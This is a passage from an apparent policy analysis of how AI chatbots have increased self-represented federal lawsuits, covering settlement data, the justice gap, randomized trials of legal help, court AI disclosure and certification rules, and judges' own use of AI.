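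AI can raise the nuisance value of a suit by making it more expensive to defend. If the cost of defense rose by 15%, as defense lawyers say it can in employment cases, the most a defendant would pay to settle the hopeless claim would rise from $15,000 to $17,250. The increase in settlements from 390 to over 900 a quarter could therefore include both people receiving money they were owed and defendants paying to avoid the cost of defense. The settlement terms would help to tell these apart, but they are usually private, and Shah and Levy's data show only that the parties settled.

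## Whether the new suits narrow the justice gap

AI may have made the courts fairer even if it has not improved anyone's chances in court. A person who could never have sued before now has a small chance of getting something, which is better than none if suing does not cost too much. Whether this narrows the justice gap depends on how closely the new plaintiffs resemble the people who go without legal help, and on what they get from suing.

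### What the 92% figure measures

The Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022) provides the standard measure of the gap. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 5,308 adults for the corporation by phone and online between October 15 and December 4, 2021. Of these, 2,003 had household incomes at or below 125% of the federal poverty level. They went through a list of 81 problems that usually raise a legal issue, such as a wrong medical bill or a landlord who won't make repairs, and identified the ones their household had faced in the past year.

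Of the low-income households, 74% had at least one of these problems and 39% had five or more. Respondents got no legal help or not enough for 92% of the problems that affected them "very much" or "severely".

Respondents sought legal help for only 25% of their serious problems, so most of that 92% consists of problems for which people never sought help. If nobody got enough help without seeking it, then for every 100 serious problems, people did not seek help with 75, sought it but did not get enough with 17, and got enough with 8. Some of the 75 may have ended well anyway, for instance because a utility company restored the power after a phone call. But 46% of those who had not sought help with a problem gave cost as a reason, and a free chatbot could plausibly help them a lot.

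The gap also affects people who are not poor. Among respondents with incomes of at least four times the poverty level, the figure comparable to the 92% was 78%. Most people above the poverty line also earn too much to get free help. At legal aid offices funded by the Legal Services Corporation, the income limit in 2026 is $19,950 for someone living alone and $41,250 for a family of four, according to the corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*. Those offices turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help.

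The corporation still uses the 92% figure because it has not published a newer survey. The last survey ended almost a year before ChatGPT came out, so it cannot show whether chatbots have changed the gap. Its findings on the kinds of help people lack can still be compared with the new federal suits to see how far they match.

### Mostly state courts, and often defendants

The first two columns of this table come from the survey. The last is a simplified guide to where such disputes go.

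| Kind of problem | Low-income households affected in a year | Usual place to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer issues, such as medical debt or a utility shutoff | 50% | State court, though federal law covers abusive debt collectors |
| Health care, such as an insurer refusing to pay | 39% | An appeal to the insurer or agency, then state or federal court |
| Income support, such as food stamps or unemployment benefits | 34% | A state agency hearing, then usually state court |
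| Housing, such as repairs or eviction | 33% | State court |
| Family and safety, such as child support or domestic violence | 26% | State court |
| Employment, such as unpaid wages or discrimination | 23% | State or federal court |

Some of the low-income households' legal problems could lead to the kinds of suits that have increased in federal court. Creditors had harassed 16% of the households, and some of those people could bring a federal claim. So could some of the workers who faced discrimination. But a tenant whose landlord won't fix the heating, or a parent who isn't receiving child support, generally has to go to state court.

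The federal increase is also tiny compared with the need. In FY2025, people without lawyers filed about 18,280 more federal suits than the average before AI. The Legal Services Corporation estimated from a four-week count in 2021 that the offices it funds give too little help, or none, with 1.4 million problems a year that qualify for aid. The additional federal suits equal about 1.3% of that number, which leaves out everyone who never contacted a legal aid office. Even if every additional suit addressed a serious unmet need, the national gap would hardly change. AI could have a much larger effect in state courts, where Stanford researchers have found signs of AI use in many complaints, but nobody has measured that effect.

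Many of the people who most need help in state court are defendants. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of the cases ended in a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant does not respond.

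Debt cases are even more one-sided. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection suits in Los Angeles. The researchers checked 188 default judgments that the court had granted to companies that buy unpaid debts. In 4% of them, the court should have refused judgment altogether, for example because the company had sued too late. In another 10%, the company had asked for too much.

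A chatbot could help defendants a lot here by explaining that the papers require a response and drafting one the same evening. But the federal data show no sign of this, as the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer has fallen. AI may also help debt buyers sue more people, as Worledge and colleagues warn. If it does, and most defendants still don't respond, AI will widen the justice gap in the courts where it is largest.

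### Who the new plaintiffs are

Cohen-Sasson's data give some clues about who is behind the federal increase. Newcomers filed 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints and 70.2% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The odds that a complaint came from a newcomer were 1.64 times as high for flagged complaints as for the others (95% interval 1.28 to 2.10).

A newcomer here is someone whose name appears for the first time among the complaints Cohen-Sasson collected, which date from FY2018 onward and cover only two categories of case. Someone who had already brought ten contract suits would therefore count as new. Two people with the same name could also be counted as one repeat filer. This method probably understates the difference between AI-flagged and other complaints, because later complaints have more earlier names to match and AI-flagged complaints are later on average.

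Newcomers can be rich or poor, and the only evidence on income is who gets a fee waiver. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterward. That drop does not by itself show that AI has failed to help poor people sue.

Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 suits a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterward. If the waiver rates apply to these suits, the number with a fee waiver still rose, from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, or 31%. The number without one rose from about 2,400 to 4,120, or 72%. So poor people are filing more suits, but they account for only about a quarter of the increase.

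The other three-quarters may still be unable to afford a lawyer. Someone who lives alone and earns $45,000 a year can probably find $405 for the filing fee, but not $10,000 for a lawyer. That income is also more than twice the limit for legal aid. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026) puts 52% of US adults in the middle class and says they would almost certainly not get a free lawyer. The fall in the waiver share is good evidence that the poorest people are not driving the increase, but it does little to show that the new plaintiffs could have hired a lawyer.

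Fee waivers also have no clear link to AI use. Among freely written complaints, 27.3% of the flagged ones and 24.4% of the others had a waiver, a gap that chance would produce about 12% of the time. This comparison leaves out people who used a court's fill-in form. They may well be poorer, and the style score is least able to detect AI in their complaints.

There is weaker evidence that AI is bringing in more women. Judging by first names, women filed 19.7% of the flagged complaints and 15.0% of the others, a borderline statistically significant difference. Both percentages are unreliable, because including names the software was less sure about raises them to 26.6% and 22.0%.

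Courts could learn much more by asking plaintiffs on the civil cover sheet whether they looked for a lawyer and, if so, why they did not hire one.

### The argument that AI widens access

Most people who sue alone with a chatbot's help would otherwise have had no help, so people with lawyers are the wrong comparison. According to MIT Technology Review, people who represent themselves include those who cannot afford a lawyer and those whose cases are too weak or too small to interest one. Even a sound case can be too small. If a lawyer takes a third of what the client recovers, a claim certain to recover $9,000 pays the lawyer $3,000, which may be less than the work costs. Before chatbots, the person with that claim often had to drop it or learn to write a complaint.

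More suits can also mean more people getting a remedy, even if each suit is no more likely to succeed:

*people who get something = number of suits × share that succeed*

Cohen-Sasson makes this point about court judgments, but judgments are too rare to matter much. If self-represented people win under 1% of cases, the 18,280 additional suits in FY2025 will produce fewer than 183 wins. Settlements matter more because the number reached within 180 days has risen by over 500 a quarter, or about 2,000 a year.

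This argument holds even if the success rate falls somewhat, because the total number of successful suits still rises as long as some of the new ones succeed and the kinds of suits people used to bring do no worse. Those earlier kinds would do worse if crowded courts became slower or stricter with everyone. So far, cases are not taking longer, but nobody has tested whether judges have become stricter.

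Lack of money is not the only thing that keeps people from getting a lawyer. Nan Zhong, the Google manager suing the universities that rejected his son, presumably earns far too much for legal aid. He told Law360 Pulse that, of the roughly 80 lawyers and organizations he approached, some did not want to take on institutions with far greater resources and others feared threats if they handled the case.

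Zhong and his son now use AI to summarize hundreds of pages of briefs and precedents, and to look for legal errors and bad citations in the universities' filings. This is ordinary work for a junior lawyer, but it is very hard for someone reading legal English as a second language. His case shows that AI can keep a plaintiff in court against well-funded opponents, but it is still pending, so it does not show that AI can help one win. It also provides little evidence about people with less education, who may find it harder to judge a chatbot's answers.

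Clearer papers can also improve how a judge treats a case. Judge Braswell of Colorado told MIT Technology Review that when she understands an argument better, she can probably "help a little bit more". A judge cannot act as the plaintiff's lawyer, but one who understands the claim can explain what is missing and let the plaintiff fix it. If Braswell is right, AI helps self-represented litigants benefit more from liberal construction, the long-standing duty of judges to read their filings generously.

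### A custody case with no lawyers

Amr Abouelmagd's dispute with his ex-wife is closer than most federal suits to the needs in the survey, because it concerned a child. Ordinary custody cases go to state court, but federal courts can hear some claims about children whom a parent has taken to another country. This case went through a federal court in Brooklyn on its way to the Supreme Court, and ChatGPT helped Abouelmagd write his many motions and objections, according to Bloomberg Law.

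His win there was probably Justice Sotomayor's denial of an emergency request from his ex-wife, which is a modest victory. He also kept up with the deadlines and paperwork of a federal case for that long without a lawyer, which is more impressive.

It is less clear that the case narrowed the justice gap, because his ex-wife had no lawyer either, and a custody win for one parent is a loss for the other. If only one of two self-represented people uses a chatbot well, that skill may decide the result instead of the facts. A chatbot does make the contest more equal when a person without a lawyer faces a company with several.

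### The worth of being heard

Going to court may have value even for people who lose. Cohen-Sasson argues that taking part in the legal system has democratic value and respects a person's dignity, and that someone whose claim a judge dismisses is in a different position from someone who could never reach a judge. He draws on procedural justice research, which finds that people care about the result and also about whether an authority listened to them and treated them fairly.

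This argument is serious, but it applies better to some cases than to others. Nearly half of the AI-flagged suits that had ended did so before the defendant answered, so many of those plaintiffs probably never spoke to a judge and may have received only a written order saying that their complaint did not state a claim. Plaintiffs may feel heard if they get a clear explanation from a judge who has obviously read the complaint, but those who wait four months for two paragraphs of boilerplate may feel worse than if they had never sued.

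The value of a hearing also depends on how many people share the judge's time. If the number of suits doubles and judges spend half as long on each, more people are heard, but less thoroughly.

### Access to drafting and access to a remedy

The main objection to the access argument is that a complaint only starts a lawsuit. Jennifer McCarty, the employment lawyer at Baker Donelson, told Law360 Pulse that "access to drafting tools is not the same as access to legal judgment". Joshua Levy told MIT Technology Review that a lawsuit is complicated and drafting is only part of it. The tenant suing two police officers also has to serve the papers on them properly, obtain the body-camera footage, question witnesses and decide whether an offer of $8,000 is fair.

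Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has widened access to drafting without a matching increase in access to remedies, because flagged complaints do no better than others. But that result shows only that AI drafting has not made each suit more successful. If people who previously could not sue now win settlements at the ordinary rate, access to remedies has increased too, as he acknowledges when discussing the effect of volume.

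Defenders of AI can also reply that litigants use chatbots to rehearse for hearings and check the other side's papers, as well as to draft. For some plaintiffs, drafting is most of the help they need. For the Vermont immigration applicants, filing could be enough to make the agency act.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a failed suit leaves the plaintiff worse off than not suing. The plaintiff may lose the filing fee and several months of effort, and could be fined for invented citations. The most serious loss is the claim itself, because if a judge dismisses a case permanently ("with prejudice"), the plaintiff generally cannot sue the same defendant again over the same events. A tenant whose good claim is dismissed this way because the complaint was badly written could therefore lose the chance to bring it later with a lawyer.

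Waiting carries the same risk, because every claim has a filing deadline. Someone who has been refused by 80 lawyers gives up very little by suing alone, but someone whom a lawyer would have represented for a share of the winnings may give up a lot. A chatbot that just starts drafting will not point this out. Most of the new plaintiffs seem to be people who would otherwise not have sued, so the first situation is probably more common. Before drafting anything, a good chatbot should still ask whether the user has tried to find a lawyer.

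### Trials of limited help before chatbots

Long before ChatGPT, researchers used randomized trials to test whether partial legal help works. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts state court. The tenants could get "unbundled" assistance, in which a lawyer helps with part of a case, for example by showing people how to fill out court forms. Legal aid lawyers then offered full representation to a randomly chosen group.

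About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered only help with forms. Tenants were assigned to the groups at random, so differences in the strength of their cases are unlikely to explain the gap. Help with forms was therefore a poor substitute for a lawyer. The trial did not test whether it was better than no help, because every group was offered some.

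A companion trial in a Massachusetts housing court had a different result. It compared full representation with help from a lawyer for the day at the courthouse. Tenants offered either one were equally likely to keep the right to stay in their homes, according to the research center J-PAL. The lawyer-for-the-day program may have been unusually good, or the court's forceful mediators and settlement-minded judge may have left little room for full representation to improve the result. Limited help can apparently work when it includes a person who can speak up at the decisive moment, which a chatbot on a phone usually can't do.

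*Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019) describes an experiment with the closest earlier equivalent to a chatbot, self-help information given to randomly chosen tenants facing eviction in an Arizona court. Tenants who got the information were no more likely to attend their hearings or get a better outcome than those who did not get it, and they were significantly more likely to end up owing their landlords more money.

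The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) summarizes a later paper that seems to report the same experiment. Tenants received a link to a website where they could investigate defenses, download court arguments and have their answers and counterclaims filled in. Hispanic tenants who got the link became more likely to face an order removing them from their homes, and tenants with corporate landlords became less likely to have the landlord drop the case.

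The researchers attribute these effects to tenants who fought back when they would otherwise have paid the rent or settled. Their resistance was too weak to win but provoked landlords into pressing for eviction. The effects on particular groups are less certain than the overall result, because a study that examines many groups will find some differences by chance. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it applies directly to a chatbot that tells a tenant to file a counterclaim without asking whether the landlord would accept a payment plan.

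A current chatbot is much more capable than that website because it can answer questions, adapt to the facts and explain the next step. These trials therefore don't show how well AI help works, but they are a good reason to measure case outcomes instead of counting the documents people file.

### Trials of AI help

No published trial seems to have done this for self-represented people who use AI. The existing experiments involve court staff, legal aid workers or law students.

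The strongest of these studies tested an AI tool for reviewing default judgments. Worledge and colleagues built it with the Los Angeles court, where staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The tool reads the case file, recommends whether each requirement is met and highlights the passages it relied on for a person to check. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed real debt cases. Those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching long documents, where errors fell by up to 62%.

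This tool could help defendants who never learn that they need to respond, and so never ask a chatbot for advice. The study found that the tool improved review, which should lead to fewer wrongful judgments if judges act on it. But the study did not change any real judgments, and the students had more time than court staff do.

In a pilot, two researchers, Chien and Kim, gave generative AI tools to legal aid workers. Law360 reports that a randomly chosen group also received extra training and support, and that 88% of this group reported positive effects, compared with 62% of those with standard access. Because everyone had the tools, the comparison shows the value of the support, not of AI itself, and it relies on the workers' own opinions. More productive staff might turn away fewer clients, but the figures do not show whether this happened.

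Legal aid offices that offer chatbots to the public have the same problem. Lone Star Legal Aid, a Texas organization that runs three chatbots, lists "How do we know whether it works?" among its unanswered questions.

In the absence of trials of AI legal help, some evidence comes from users' own accounts. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzed Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems. Among posts that described a clear consequence, just over two-thirds reported a good one, and good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1. That ratio is almost certainly too favorable, because people are more likely to post about a victory than a defeat. Users reported success in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% of those where the opponent had one, which is the usual situation for self-represented plaintiffs in federal court.

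Researchers have tested models' legal advice on simulated clients, but nobody seems to have measured the advice that real people get. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) states that there is no empirical evidence on the quality of chatbots' legal advice, which is a bit too strong given the simulated tests. The same paper notes that the advice is changing. In 2023, Anthropic's written principles for its chatbot favored answers that suggested a lawyer and avoided seeming to give specific legal advice. In the 2026 version, Anthropic says that the chatbot can be like a "brilliant friend" with a lawyer's knowledge. Results from a trial of a cautious older chatbot might therefore be of little use in judging current ones.

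Better evidence may come from Los Angeles. Stanford announced in August 2026 that its researchers would test the default-judgment tool in the real court, along with an AI tool that refers people to suitable legal help and an AI-assisted system for settling disputes online. David Engstrom, a law professor who helps lead the work, sees "massive access-widening potential" in AI. But according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), he favors tools that don't depend on complex legal reasoning, because false information and bias hurt low-income people most.

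*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) describes a related trial with a suitable design, though it does not test a chatbot. The researchers planned to include 20,000 Los Angeles eviction cases and use the last digit of each case number to assign different notices, online filing links and text reminders. They will use court records to see whether tenants filed an answer, lost by default, found a lawyer or faced an eviction order. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

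The registration also shows how many cases such a trial needs. If the usual share of people with some outcome is *p* and each group has *n* people, the smallest difference that the trial would probably detect is roughly:

*2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)*

Multiplying the standard error of the difference between groups by 2.8 gives the smallest effect that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual standard of significance. About 40% of the Los Angeles tenants normally file an answer, so with 10,000 cases in each group, the trial could detect an increase of 1.9 percentage points from text reminders.

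The same formula suggests that a federal trial would be feasible. About 23% of the self-represented cases that end early now settle. To detect a rise to 28%, a trial would need about 1,100 such cases in each group, or 2,200 in total. People without lawyers file over 41,000 suits a year. Researchers could not stop the comparison group from using ordinary chatbots, so they would have to test a better tool, such as one that interviews the plaintiff about missing facts and gives an honest estimate of the odds. If only half the people with access used it, the average effect would halve and the trial would need four times as many cases. Researchers would also have to follow the cases well beyond 180 days and ask plaintiffs how much they received.

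## What courts and lawmakers are doing

A rule that makes suing harder will stop some people with good claims as well as people with hopeless ones. If a rule had turned away 100 randomly chosen suits from the additional self-represented suits that ended within 180 days, it would have spared judges roughly 65 dismissals and prevented about 25 settlements. To do better than random selection, a rule has to separate weak suits from sound ones, but many current rules depend on something else, such as whether the plaintiff paid the filing fee or used a chatbot.

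### Screening and filing restrictions

Courts filter out weak suits mainly through a rule for fee-waiver cases. The judge must dismiss such a case at any stage if it is frivolous or malicious, states no valid claim, or seeks money from someone who is immune, such as a judge being sued over a ruling.

This filter now covers a smaller share of self-represented cases because, by Cohen-Sasson's figures, people without a fee waiver filed about three-quarters of the additional suits. When the plaintiff has paid the filing fee, a judge can dismiss the suit before the defendant responds if the court lacks jurisdiction, but generally has no duty to check whether the claim is valid. The defendant usually has to hire a lawyer and file a motion to dismiss.

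Courts could screen every self-represented complaint, which would save defendants money but take more of the judges' scarce time. It would also delay people with good claims. A tenant who pays the $405 filing fee can now have the complaint delivered to the two police officers straight away, and the city may offer to settle, while a tenant with a fee waiver has to wait for a judge to read the complaint first.

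Congress has stricter fee-waiver rules for prisoners. After three dismissals for frivolousness, malice or failure to state a claim, a prisoner can't get another waiver unless in imminent danger of serious physical injury. Extending this rule to everyone would deter some repeat filers, but only those who can't afford the filing fee. It would also count honest mistakes toward the limit, because a complaint can be dismissed for failure to state a claim just for leaving out a fact.

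A court can also order a particular person to get permission before filing new complaints. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), the federal appeals court for the western states set four conditions. The judge must give the person a chance to object, list the filings that justify the order, explain why they were frivolous or harassing, and restrict only the kind of filing that the person has abused. A judge then reads each new complaint before the clerk accepts it, so a sound claim can still proceed, but more slowly.

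These orders are well targeted because they depend on what a person has already filed. They suit someone like Donald Sauve, whose later papers the court ordered its staff to shred. But they can't do much about the overall increase, since newcomers filed 79% of the AI-flagged complaints.

In *Celli v. New York City* (2025), which Ropes & Gray summarize, federal judge John Cronan of New York found that AI had "transparently authored" most of a plaintiff's frivolous motions. He warned that if the plaintiff filed more frivolous motions, the plaintiff would have to swear that no AI tool had helped create a filing, and could not submit anything that incorporated AI. These restrictions might slow down a prolific filer, but they would also make a motion with merit harder to write. Limiting the number or length of the plaintiff's motions would address the burden on the court more directly.

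### Disclosure in Texas, certification in New York

The Northern District of Texas, which includes Dallas, has one of the clearest disclosure rules. The district court's *2024 Local Rules Amendments* require anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The judge can also order the filer to identify the parts that AI helped prepare.

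The rule does not cover complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) describes a self-represented man's suit against a credit union. The judge ruled that the man could not have broken the rule even if he had used AI to write his amended complaint, because a complaint is not a brief. His breach of contract claim also survived a motion to dismiss.

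New York's state courts chose nearly the opposite policy. Their rule, Part 161, took effect on June 1, 2026 and applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves, according to Mondaq's *New York's Part 161*. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Part 161. Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, courts should not prohibit AI or require people to disclose its use, because anyone who files a paper has the same ordinary duties whether or not they used AI. People who use AI must still check that their papers contain no fabricated material.

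A New York court can still adopt its own AI rule, and the state court system provides a model. Pospis Law's *New York Courts’ New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) quotes the model rule, under which anyone who signs a paper certifies that they have reviewed it and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A false certification can lead to a penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026) reported that the courts' AI advisory committee had argued that this approach was the "best way to combat AI-generated hallucinations", preferring it to a ban or a disclosure requirement.

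The Texas rule requires filers to disclose their use of AI, while New York's requires them to check the cases they cite. Someone who drafts a brief with a chatbot and checks every case but doesn't mention the chatbot breaks the Texas rule and satisfies New York's. Someone who discloses the chatbot on the first page but checks nothing, and cites two cases that don't exist, satisfies the Texas disclosure rule and breaks New York's, although the invented cases would also violate Rule 11 in Texas.

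Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Texas penalized a Dallas lawyer in October 2025 under the disclosure rule and Rule 11, but not for fake citations. In *Perez v. Evans* (2025), which Ropes & Gray also list, a self-represented plaintiff in federal court in New York stated seventeen times in one document that he was using ChatGPT. The document still contained invented cases and quotations. The judge called such errors "a tremendous waste" of time but did not penalize the plaintiff, partly because he had been open about using ChatGPT.

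Disclosure tells the judge and the other side which filings to check first, but this becomes less useful as more people use AI. If 70 of every 100 filings disclose AI use, the court still has to check those 70, and it can't safely skip the other 30 because some of them will have been written with AI that wasn't disclosed.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that these rules are redundant for lawyers, who already have a duty to check their citations, and that learning each judge's requirements could cancel out the benefits of AI. The rules are less redundant for self-represented people, many of whom do not know that chatbots invent cases, and could serve as a warning to them. The Eastern District of Texas has rules that caution both lawyers and self-represented people about AI's factual and legal errors, according to one of the court's orders. Such a warning works only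 if people see it before they file, so the court's complaint form would be a better place for it than the local rules.

Some AI disclosure requirements for self-represented people are broad and carry serious consequences. A 2025 standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia requires them to disclose any use of AI in preparing a document, name the tool, and certify under penalty of perjury that they have independently checked the result. Since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, someone could easily break this rule without realizing it.

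In New York's federal courts, the requirements for using AI depend on the judge. Ropes & Gray reports that Judge Vernon Broderick requires people to disclose AI use in preparing any document and to certify that they have checked the parts AI drafted. If they leave out the certificate, he may strike the filing. Plaintiffs learn which judge has their case only after filing the complaint, so complying from the start is hard. If someone misses the requirement later, the judge could strike even a good response to a motion to dismiss.

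After the plaintiffs in *Button v. Doherty* (2025) cited nonexistent cases, Judge Cronan required them, if they used AI again, to certify that they had personally reviewed their citations and to explain how they had done so. This is fairer than a rule for everyone because it applies only to people who have already made the mistake and know what they have to fix.

### Whether most districts require certification

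Shah and Levy's claim that most district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing seems to be wrong. As of November 2025, none of New York's four federal districts had a district-wide disclosure rule, only the orders and rules of individual judges, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

Ropes & Gray's tracker is the closest thing to a national count of court orders and rules on AI. By December 2025, it had 190 entries that required disclosure or verification, 479 that suggested caution and five that prohibited AI. Many entries apply only to a single case or a single judge's court, and some come from state courts. Shah and Levy may have inferred from the large number of orders that most districts had a rule. The mistake doesn't affect their filing counts, but it makes the existing restrictions look more uniform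 than they are.

A national rule could replace this patchwork, but none seems close. In an October letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) wrote that the committee on civil rules had no pending proposal about AI. The judiciary had published one AI rule for comment, Rule 707, but it concerned machine-generated evidence at trial, so it would not have changed how people draft complaints.

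By November 2026, the judiciary's AI rulemaking had stalled. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were close to shelving it because of concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The judiciary also doesn't systematically track how often judges take action over AI in filings, so it has little evidence on whether the existing rules work.

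### More judges and magistrate judges

Adding judges could help courts handle more cases without turning anyone away. In December 2024, President Biden vetoed a bill that would have created 66 district judgeships over about a decade, roughly 10% more than the existing 677. Shah and Levy wrote in March 2026 that they did not expect an influx of judges. Even if a new law created more judgeships, filling them would take time because the Senate has to confirm each judge.

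Official tables show that, excluding northern Florida's mass litigation, the courts received about 247,000 non-prisoner civil cases in FY2025, 14% more than the pre-AI average of about 216,000. The 66 judgeships would not quite have matched that increase, even if they had all existed at once. Still, some people exaggerate how many more judges the courts need. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Shlomo Klapper, founder of the legal AI company Learned Hand, told a Stanford conference that federal court filings had grown 346% since 2004. The official tables show nothing close to that growth for ordinary civil suits.

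Shah and Levy also suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges. This reliably saves district judges time only if both sides agree to let the magistrate judge decide the whole case. Without that consent, a second judge reviews any recommended dismissal the plaintiff objects to, so the total work could increase.

Self-represented plaintiffs might consent to a magistrate judge more often if courts explained that one could reach their case sooner. They would give up little, since they would still get a full decision and could appeal. It is harder to predict whether defendants would consent.

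Shah and Levy's most radical idea is a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. This could make sense for routine disputes over small debts, but their "simple" group also includes the kinds of cases that people often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights cases. The tenant's suit against the police officers would be in that group even if it turned on a difficult constitutional question. If the court selected cases by category, people without lawyers would disproportionately get the AI instead of a judge. Selecting cases by difficulty would be fairer, but someone would have to read each complaint first.

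### Forms, court chatbots and readable filings

Better forms could improve access to justice and ease court overload, because a complete complaint is less likely to be dismissed and easier for the judge to assess. A civil rights form could ask for each defendant's name, what that person did, and when and where it happened. It could also state that a complaint does not need to cite cases, and that chatbots sometimes invent them. Earlier self-help programs had no measurable effect on who won judgments, so courts should test a new form before relying on it.

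Florida has introduced a multilingual chatbot that guides self-represented people through court filings, according to Saxena. A court's own chatbot can use the correct local rules and forms, which a commercial one may get wrong. But a court has to stay neutral. Its chatbot can explain how to file a motion more easily than it can advise someone to drop a case, so the people who most need an honest opinion of their chances will still have to get it elsewhere.

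Courts can also use AI to read filings. In September 2026, Sidney Thomas, a federal appeals judge who leads the judiciary's AI task force, said the Ninth Circuit appeals court now uses AI to turn handwritten papers into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49% of that court's appeals the previous year, often by hand. These details come from InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against their procedural and technical requirements.

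Converting handwriting to typed text gives the court some of the benefit that Judge Braswell sees in AI-drafted motions, without requiring the litigant to use a chatbot or introducing extra legal arguments and invented cases. The main risk is that the software misreads a name or a date, so staff need to keep the original beside the typed version. Checking technical requirements also saves staff time, but it could hurt self-represented people if the court rejected more papers for small defects instead of helping them fix the problems.

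Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that some federal judges, including members of the Judicial AI Consortium, a group of judges interested in AI, want courts to adapt how they manage cases instead of restricting access. In interviews described in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, other judges expressed "unease" about self-represented people using AI, and one reported "dramatic" increases in their filings.

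### Whether judges may draft opinions with AI

Citing interim guidance from 2024, Shah and Levy argue that courts cannot keep up by using AI themselves, because the Judicial Conference prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with it. If they were right, litigants could use AI to write more while judges could not use it to respond.

In its letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts described interim guidance on AI that went to all federal judges and staff on July 31, 2025. The guidance contains "general, non-technical suggestions" and is meant to let people use AI and experiment with it. It cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding a case, and recommends extreme caution on novel legal questions. Under the guidance, judges should verify whatever AI produces, remain accountable for it, and consider whether to disclose that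 they used it.

The letter doesn't mention a ban on drafting with AI. The guidance isn't public and may be stricter than the letter suggests, but a letter about AI errors in two judges' rulings would probably have mentioned a ban. Under the guidance as the letter describes it, a judge should not let AI decide whether the tenant's complaint is plausible. But the judge could decide that personally, ask AI to draft the summary of the facts, and then check the draft.

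Local policies may be stricter. Each of the 94 districts is responsible for its own policy on using AI, according to Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). The task force has 24 members and has identified more than 60 issues. It has made 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance, and expected to produce further guidance within a year of September 2026.

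Judges already use AI in their work. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a random sample of federal judges. Of the 502 judges emailed, 112 answered, according to beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and most of those who answered used AI at least occasionally. A law professor told the Stanford conference that over 60% of federal judges had used AI at least once, probably citing this survey. If 60% of the 112 had used it, that is about 67 judges, or 13% of everyone contacted. Judges who use AI may have been more willing to answer, so the true share is probably between 13% and 60%.

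Some judges' uses of AI come close to drafting an opinion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), judges have tried AI for jury instructions, questions for hearings and procedural histories, the parts of opinions that recount what has happened in the case so far. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

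The R Street Institute reports that Allison Goddard, the magistrate judge in California, keeps an AI model open all day to search case records, and that Rodriguez uses one to summarize testimony. Both refuse to use AI for decisions that require more discretion, such as bail. The National Center for State Courts similarly classes automated decisions about jail or family relations as unacceptable, and drafting opinions with AI as a moderate risk that requires someone to check the result for accuracy.

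A busy judge might not check AI output carefully. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out nonexistent allegations, misstated outcomes and invented quotations. A lawyer would probably notice such errors, but a self-represented plaintiff might not. An AI summary of a rambling complaint could also leave out the one fact that makes the claim valid, and the judge would then unknowingly dismiss a valid claim. Courts should therefore spend some of the time that AI saves on a self-represented case reading the original complaint.

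### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Other proposals would regulate the chatbot instead of the person using it. Every state restricts who can practice law, and an unlicensed person who gives legal advice or represents someone else can face penalties for unauthorized practice. People may represent themselves, so the tenant can write a complaint, but an unlicensed friend generally can't write it for them. It is unclear whether a chatbot is more like the friend or like a book of sample complaints.

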